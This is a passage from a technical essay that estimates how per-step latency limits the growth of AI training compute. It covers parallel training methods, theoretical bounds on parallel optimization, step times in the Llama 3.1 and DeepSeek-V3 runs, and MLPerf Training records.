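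Developers may be able to get even the fourfold gain more simply, by using larger batches. Two batches of 4 million tokens in flight at once put as many tokens through the layers as a single batch of 8 million, in the same time. Stale gradients therefore help only if two steps with slightly outdated gradients improve the model more than one step with a batch twice as large. Zmushko and colleagues found that the penalty from stale gradients was nearly zero with small batches but large with big ones. A developer who has already raised the batch size to its useful limit would probably gain little from adding a delay.

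Asynchronous pipelines have a clearer advantage for developers who want to keep their chips busy. The latency limit of 3e30 FLOP for efficient training assumes 2L microbatches per step in a model with L layers. PipeDream-2BW needs only about L microbatches, which halves the shortest efficient step and raises the limit to about 1e31 FLOP.

### Solving for many layers at once

If a chip knew the activations halfway up a model before the lower half had calculated them, it could start on the upper half immediately. *Predict Globally, Correct Locally* (2019) uses this example to show that two processors could at best halve the time for a step. These activations aren't known in advance, so the method has to guess them and then correct the guess.

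Multigrid methods do this for many layers. Engineers developed them for physical simulations, where a computer advances a system through many small time steps. *Layer-Parallel Training of Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2018) treats the layers of a network as such time steps. Jiang, Cyr and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Parallel Training for Transformers*, adapted the method to transformers. With groups of four layers, it works roughly like this:

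1. Guess the activations at the start of every group.
2. Run all the groups at the same time from these guesses.
3. Compare each group's output with the guess that the next group started from.
4. Run a shortened network in order, with one layer standing in for each group of four, to carry the corrections from the first group to the last.
5. Correct the guesses, and repeat if they are still too far off.

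For 128 layers, the fourth part passes through 32 layers in order and the rest adds the time of about eight more, so one round takes about as long as passing through 40 layers in order. The backward pass can use the same method. If one round were always enough, the chain would shrink to about a third of its length and the ceiling would rise about ninefold.

Stopping after one round leaves a systematic error in the gradients, so averaging over many steps doesn't remove it. Jiang and colleagues trained a 128-layer version of BERT this way on four GPUs. The loss matched that of ordinary training at first, then rose above it and stopped improving. They found the same pattern in a 20-layer GPT model and a 32-layer image model, although for those two they ran only the backward pass in parallel.

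To fix this, they check every few hundred batches whether another round still reduces the mismatch between groups. When it no longer does, they switch to ordinary training, and the loss returns to its normal course. The switch came after about 70,000 batches for BERT, 6,000 for GPT and 1,000 for the image model. If a run could use the method for the first half of its steps, at a third of the normal time per step, it could fit 1.5 times as many steps in the same time, which would raise the ceiling on training compute by a factor of 2.25.

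Large language models may be poor candidates for the method. One layer can stand in for four only if neighbouring layers change a token's vector in similar ways. Liu and colleagues measured these changes in trained models and found them only weakly related from one layer to the next.

Other methods start with a guess for every layer and update all the guesses at once. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) explains that at least one more layer is exactly right after each round, so a chain of L layers needs at most L rounds. Running all L rounds saves no time, so these methods help only when the guesses converge in far fewer.

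The same idea could in principle apply to training steps instead of layers. *ParaTTT* (2026) does this on a small scale, for a layer containing a small network that is trained by gradient descent as the layer processes a text. Solving for all these inner updates together was 32 times as fast as working through the text in blocks, at the same 1.3% error on 4,096 tokens. Applying this to the main training run would mean guessing the weights of an entire large model at many future steps, and there is no comparable test of that.

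### Models trained apart and merged later

Developers can also avoid exchanges almost entirely by training several models separately. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) trained copies of a language model on different kinds of text, such as legal or scientific writing, and combined the resulting experts. The combination predicted text better than a single model trained with the same amount of compute. This worked only when each expert specialized, as experts trained on random portions of the data performed poorly when combined.

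*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) combines such experts into one mixture-of-experts model. It uses their feed-forward networks as the experts, averages the attention weights over all the copies, and then trains the combined model jointly so that it learns where to send each token.

These methods fit more tokens into the same number of serial steps. Eight models trained side by side, each at the latency ceiling, would use 1.8e32 FLOP in total. But total compute grows only in proportion to the number of models, whereas a single run that could process eight times as many tokens would use 64 times the compute. Each model also learns from only its own share of the text. The initial shared training and the final joint training must still run their steps in order, which leaves less time for training the models separately.

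### How many rounds any method needs

Mathematicians have studied a simplified version of the problem since the 1990s. An algorithm searches for the lowest point of an unknown function of d variables. In each round it can learn the function's value and gradient at many points, but it has to choose all of them before it sees any of that round's results. Rounds correspond to training steps, and the points in a round correspond roughly to the examples in a batch.

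Nemirovski's *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (1994) considers convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima, but may have sharp creases. With K points per round, reaching an error of ε on the hardest of these functions takes at least a constant times

(d / ln(2Kd))^(1/3) × ln(1/ε)

rounds. K appears only inside a logarithm, so extra points hardly help. With a trillion variables, going from a thousand points per round to a million lowers the bound by just 6%.

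Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, arrived at a similar construction without knowing of Nemirovski's. They measured distance in the ordinary way and showed that parallel search cannot beat the usual one-point-at-a-time rate for up to about d^(1/3) rounds. Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization*, extended this to about √d rounds. After N rounds, the error on their hardest function is still at least

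1 / (4√N),

even if the number of points per round grows as any fixed power of d. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many rounds, and an error of 0.01 takes at least 625. Ordinary gradient descent achieves the same rate with a single point per round.

The proofs hide information so that an algorithm can find it only one piece at a time. A basic version of the hard function is

f(x) = the largest of (vᵢ · x − i × γ), for i from 1 to N,

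where the vᵢ are secret random directions at right angles to each other and γ is a small number. Only the largest term affects the value and the gradient. In a space with very many dimensions, a guess is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction the algorithm hasn't discovered yet. The terms for later directions then stay small, and the growing penalty i × γ keeps them below the earlier ones. One round therefore reveals the next direction and nothing beyond it, but getting close to the minimum requires all N.

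### Why the bounds do not settle the matter for neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex, but a similar bound holds for smooth functions whether or not they are convex. In *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2025) proved that finding a point where the gradient is shorter than ε can take on the order of 1/ε² rounds in high dimensions, however many points the algorithm tries in each round. Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, found the same for another class of non-convex functions, although parallel search does save rounds in one dimension.

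A more serious objection is that all these results concern the worst function in a class. Mathematicians designed those functions to reveal one direction per round, and there is no evidence that a language model's loss has this structure. Easier functions can allow faster methods. *The Minimax Complexity of Federated Optimization under Interpolation* (2026) recounts that local updates, as in DiLoCo, always do better than one large batch on quadratic functions but not on all convex ones. Woodworth (2021) showed in *The Minimax Complexity of Distributed Optimization* that a simple form of local updates is not the best method in general, and discussed extra assumptions that might allow better methods.

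The convex bound also does not apply to runs this long. Beyond about √d rounds, where d is the number of parameters, parallel methods can beat gradient descent even on the hardest convex functions. For a model with 440 trillion parameters, √d is about 21 million, while the run at the ceiling has 2.2 billion steps. The method that Bubeck and colleagues propose for this range is impractical because the number of gradients it needs grows as d^(4/3).

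The bounds also allow improvements by a constant factor. A method that always needed a third as many rounds as gradient descent would be consistent with all of these theorems and would raise the ceiling ninefold. The theorems count rounds but not the time each one takes, so they place no limit on methods such as multigrid that try to calculate a single gradient faster.

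## Step times measured in large training runs and in MLPerf

In well-documented training runs, a step takes several seconds or more, which is over a thousand times the floor of 4 × L × 9 microseconds that follows from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula. The largest entries in MLPerf, an industry benchmark, probably take between a few tenths of a second and a few seconds per step. The floor doesn't matter yet because chips still have far too much arithmetic to do in each step.

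### Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 H100s. According to its technical report, the batch grew from 4 million tokens to 8 million almost immediately and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. Most steps therefore processed 2,048 passages of 8,192 tokens, or 16.8 million tokens. A step of that size takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million, or 4.1e19 FLOP. Meta reports about 400 teraFLOP per second per chip, so a step on 16,384 chips takes about 6.2 seconds.

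DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3 allows a more direct calculation of step time. Training on a trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 88 hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for export to China. After an early ramp-up, each batch contained 15,360 passages of 4,096 tokens, or 62.9 million tokens, so a trillion tokens took about 15,900 steps of 19.9 seconds each.

These inputs are consistent with each other. At the same rate, the full 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, which matches DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. The model uses 37 billion parameters per token, so each chip must have done about 340 teraFLOP per second, which is plausible for an H800.

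| Run | Layers | Chips | Tokens per step | Steps in the run | Time per step | Floor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 16.8 million | 1.1 million | 6.2 seconds | 4.5 milliseconds | 1,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 2,048 | 62.9 million | 240,000 | 19.9 seconds | 2.2 milliseconds | 9,100 |

If every step had taken only its minimum time, Llama's run would have finished in about 83 minutes and DeepSeek's in 9.

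DeepSeek's steps are longer than Llama's mainly because it used fewer chips and larger batches. Each chip processes 30,720 tokens per step, compared with 1,024 for Llama. The steps are only about three times as long, rather than thirty, because a token in DeepSeek-V3 needs an eleventh of the arithmetic.

The floor leaves out some delays that occur in real schedules. Meta split Llama's layers into 16 pipeline stages and sent 16 microbatches through them in each step. A chip with eight layers therefore performs about 770 multiplications in a row, six per layer for each microbatch. With a fixed delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, the total is 7 milliseconds. Even with the 55 microseconds calculated for an exchange across 16 servers, the total would be 42 milliseconds, less than 1% of the step.

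### Step times on newer chips

Newer hardware has shortened these steps only by a small factor. In June 2026, NVIDIA reported that its GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 at 6,338 tokens per second per chip, about 4.1 times the rate of DeepSeek's H800s. If 2,048 GB300s kept that speed with DeepSeek's original batch, a step would take 4.8 seconds, still 2,200 times the floor. Software changes over the previous three months had raised the speed per chip by 27%.

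Reaching the 2.2-millisecond floor at that speed per chip would take about 4.5 million GB300s, each with only 14 tokens' worth of work per step. The bandwidth limits described earlier would slow the chips down long before a run used that many.

The speed tests by Fan and colleagues give a similar result. At 13.0 exaFLOP per second and about 100 million tokens per step, every 10 billion parameters used per token add about 0.46 seconds to the step, so a model that used 50 billion would need 2.3 seconds.

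### How far the largest runs are from the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing 4.2-fold a year. On that trend, they expected utilization to start falling in about three years, around late 2027, and latency to stop growth in about seven, around late 2031. At the same rate, the 5e25 FLOP of the largest known run in 2024 would grow to about 9e26 FLOP in late 2026.

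At least one leading developer, Anthropic, appears to be below that trend. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on how Anthropic's models have improved. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) recounts that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. That figure includes post-training, according to the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

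"Most" leaves room for larger runs. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov considers 3e26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5e27 for a model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. These are an outsider's guesses, but they help to show the distances involved:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Growth needed to reach 2e28 | Growth needed to reach 2e31 |
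|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 200-fold | 200,000-fold |
| 3e26 | Guess for Claude Fable 5.0 | 67-fold | 67,000-fold |
| 1.5e27 | Guess for a run starting in 2027 | 13-fold | 13,000-fold |

At 4.2-fold growth a year, a developer at 3e26 FLOP in late 2026 would reach 2e28 FLOP in late 2029, or in late 2028 if it started from 1.5e27 FLOP in early 2027. The forecast put the threshold about three years away. Two years later, it still looks two to three years away for Anthropic. Other developers may have done larger runs without publishing the numbers.

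A shortage of chips doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and that the capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs with the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s. A three-month run at the 2e28 threshold needs roughly 2.4 million H100s. No single developer has all those chips for one run, but the industry now makes enough in a few months.

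Kaplan attributes the low compute totals to fast algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital. If developers can keep improving models without much larger runs, they will approach the latency wall more slowly than the 2024 trend implied. They could also use the compute they save for larger runs, so the low 2026 totals don't show that the trend has ended.

### What MLPerf Training measures

MLPerf Training is a set of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Each benchmark measures the time a system needs to train a model to a fixed quality target on a fixed dataset. Under the rules described in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training*, companies run each benchmark several times, discard the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. Even so, results for language models are uncertain by about 5% either way.

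In MLPerf's closed division, companies must all train the same model, and the rules prescribe many of the settings. In the open division, they can change the model or how they train it. Companies choose the number of chips in both divisions. If a closed-division run reaches the target with less data than the reference version does with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the result to the expected amount of data.

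How informative an MLPerf result is depends partly on the benchmark's target. The benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B stops when the log perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error, falls to 5.6. At that level, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 270 equally likely tokens. An older MLPerf benchmark based on GPT-3 had a target of 2.69, which corresponds to about 15 tokens.

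### The records

In November 2025, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B to the target in 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell chips, 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell result of the previous round. The gain came partly from using twice as many chips and partly from faster software and 4-bit arithmetic. By June 2026 the record was 7.07 minutes, on 8,192 chips in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

DeepSeek-V3 joined the benchmark in June 2026. The cloud company CoreWeave trained it to the target in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GB300s. In November, NVIDIA (2026) reported 4.14 minutes on 1,024 chips of its new Vera Rubin generation, compared with 8.03 minutes on the same number of GB300s. The fastest DeepSeek-V3 entry of that round ran on 10,240 GB300s, the largest cluster in the round. Azure also used 10,240 chips, of the older GB200 type (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*).

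A step time can't be calculated from a time-to-train without the number of steps, but the speed of the chips narrows the range. At 6,338 tokens per second per chip, 1,024 GB300s would process about 3.1 billion tokens in 8.03 minutes. At the same speed, the 8,192 chips in the two-minute run would process 6.3 billion. If the two-minute run needed between 3.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, it took 0.02 to 0.04 seconds per million tokens.

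A step with 16.8 million tokens would then have taken 0.3 to 0.65 seconds, or 150 to 300 times the floor. A step with 62.9 million tokens, as in DeepSeek's own run, would have taken 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. These estimates assume that the November run on 1,024 chips was about as fast per chip as the run NVIDIA measured in June.

Llama 3.1 405B needs too much arithmetic for steps near the latency floor when batches contain millions of tokens. A Blackwell chip can do at most about 1e16 FLOP per second with 4-bit numbers, so 8,192 of them need at least 0.03 seconds for each million tokens. A step could be as short as the 4.5-millisecond floor only with a batch below about 150,000 tokens, or 18 passages of 8,192 tokens for the entire cluster. GB300s reached a more realistic 1,648 teraFLOP per second per chip on DeepSeek-V3. At that speed, batches of 8 to 17 million tokens would take 1.5 to 3 seconds.

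The November 2026 round also included reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and learns from their scores. The benchmark, which uses the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5, took 10.44 minutes on 1,024 Vera Rubin chips. Reinforcement learning has a much higher latency floor because the model must write each answer one token at a time. With DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 9 microseconds per multiplication, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes at least 11 seconds, about 5,000 times the floor for a pre-training step. Developers can hide some of this delay by starting new answers before the previous update is finished, but the model then learns from answers produced with slightly older weights.

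### Why twice the chips do not halve the time

Comparing results on the same type of chip removes the effect of faster hardware. In the table, efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of chips increased. The results come from NVIDIA, Koparkar and MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*, a collection of statements by the companies that took part.

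| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Time (minutes) | Speed-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Vera Rubin | 256 to 1,024 | 16 to 4.14 | 3.9 | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 5.54 to 3.09 | 1.8 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 4,096 to 8,192 | 3.09 to 2.02 | 1.5 | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Blackwell | 2,560 to 5,120 | 18.79 to 10 | 1.9 | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | B200 | 8 to 64 | 96.46 to 26.98 | 3.6 | 45% |

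CoreWeave's training ran 2.7 times as fast on 8,192 chips as on 2,048, an overall scaling efficiency of 69%. CoreWeave calls this near-linear, but the uncertainty of about 5% in each result could explain only several percentage points of the 31-point shortfall from linear scaling.

GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model, loses more than half its efficiency on only 64 chips. Different companies ran the two entries in that row, so some of the loss may come from their software. But Cisco also reports, in a statement published by MLCommons, that doubling its number of chips gave 76 to 80% efficiency when training small language models. A small model has less arithmetic to divide among chips, so its efficiency should fall sooner as chips are added.

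DeepSeek-V3's results resemble Amdahl's law, in which one part of a run shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of chips and another always takes the same time. If the runs follow this pattern, going from 2,048 to 4,096 chips implies a fixed part of about 38 seconds, and going from 4,096 to 8,192 implies about 57 seconds, which would be nearly half of the two-minute run.

Very little of the 38 seconds can be due to the latency floor. With batches of 16.8 million tokens, 3.1 billion tokens take about 190 steps. At the floor of 2.2 milliseconds per step, those steps would take 0.4 seconds in total. Raising the delay to 55 microseconds per multiplication would increase the total to 2.5 seconds. A run at the 2.2-millisecond floor would need about 17,000 steps to last 38 seconds, and each of the 8,192 chips would then process only about 22 tokens per step.

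Larger batches are a more likely cause. When a company adds chips, it often enlarges the batch to keep them busy, and beyond the critical batch size the model needs more tokens to reach the same quality. This effect can be large. When Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack in the open division, shortening the learning-rate warmup to 150 steps cut the time from 475 to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50 minutes.

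A smaller batch doesn't make the chips faster, so HPE's model must have reached the target with far fewer tokens, perhaps a third as many. In an MLPerf result, the extra tokens used with a larger batch look like poor scaling, although every chip may be working at full speed. In the DeepSeek-V3 entries, the run on 8,192 chips used 46% more chip time than the run on 2,048, which could mean that the chips were slower, that the model needed more tokens, or both.

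Other losses do make the steps themselves slower. NVIDIA lists how much its engineers gained on DeepSeek-V3 by reducing several of them:

- Hiding the exchange of tokens between experts behind arithmetic, which mainly addresses bandwidth, made training 8% faster.
- Launching the whole step as one CUDA graph and fusing kernels gave a gain of more than 8%.
- Speeding up the routing of tokens to experts gave 5%.
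- Dividing the layers more evenly between pipeline stages, so that chips waited less for the slowest stage, saved 4%.

The CUDA graph removes launch delays and reduces the effect of stragglers. Without it, the CPUs in different servers take slightly different times to prepare the same work, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones at every exchange. NVIDIA found that these differences can add up to cascading delays on clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

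On GPT-OSS-20B, the same combination of graphs and fused kernels made training 93% faster, nearly halving the time. Some of that gain came from moving less data to and from memory, but fixed delays clearly matter in current training when the model is small and the chips are fast. These delays are in the software, though, and engineers removed many of them without changing the order in which layers and steps have to run.

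### From a few minutes to a few months

MLPerf results are good evidence on step times because they come from runs that do everything a real training step requires, on clusters of up to 10,240 chips. A company can't get a fast result by skipping the exchange of gradients or using a batch size that is useless for training, since the model still has to reach the quality target. Companies tune their entries heavily, so the results are close to the best that current hardware and software can do.

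The results are less informative about a run that lasts months. DeepSeek-V3's benchmark covers roughly 3 to 6 billion tokens, or 0.02 to 0.04% of the original run's 14.8 trillion. If the model starts from random weights, the critical batch size is still small at that stage, so large batches waste more data than they would over most of a long run. In this respect, MLPerf would understate the efficiency of large clusters.

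In other respects it makes them look better. Meta's report on Llama 3.1 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At that rate per chip, a seven-minute benchmark on half as many chips would have only about a 2% chance of being interrupted. A short run also can't show whether training with 4-bit arithmetic stays stable over trillions of tokens. In its November 2025 entries, NVIDIA switched to 8-bit numbers for the last few steps to improve accuracy.

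By NVIDIA's own numbers, a full-size run would still take days, although the company concludes that its customers can compress training cycles of several months into minutes or hours. At 6,338 tokens per second per chip, 8,192 GB300s would need 3.3 days to process DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, even if nothing failed and the cluster's size didn't reduce efficiency. With DeepSeek's original batch size, each step would take 1.2 seconds, about 550 times the floor.
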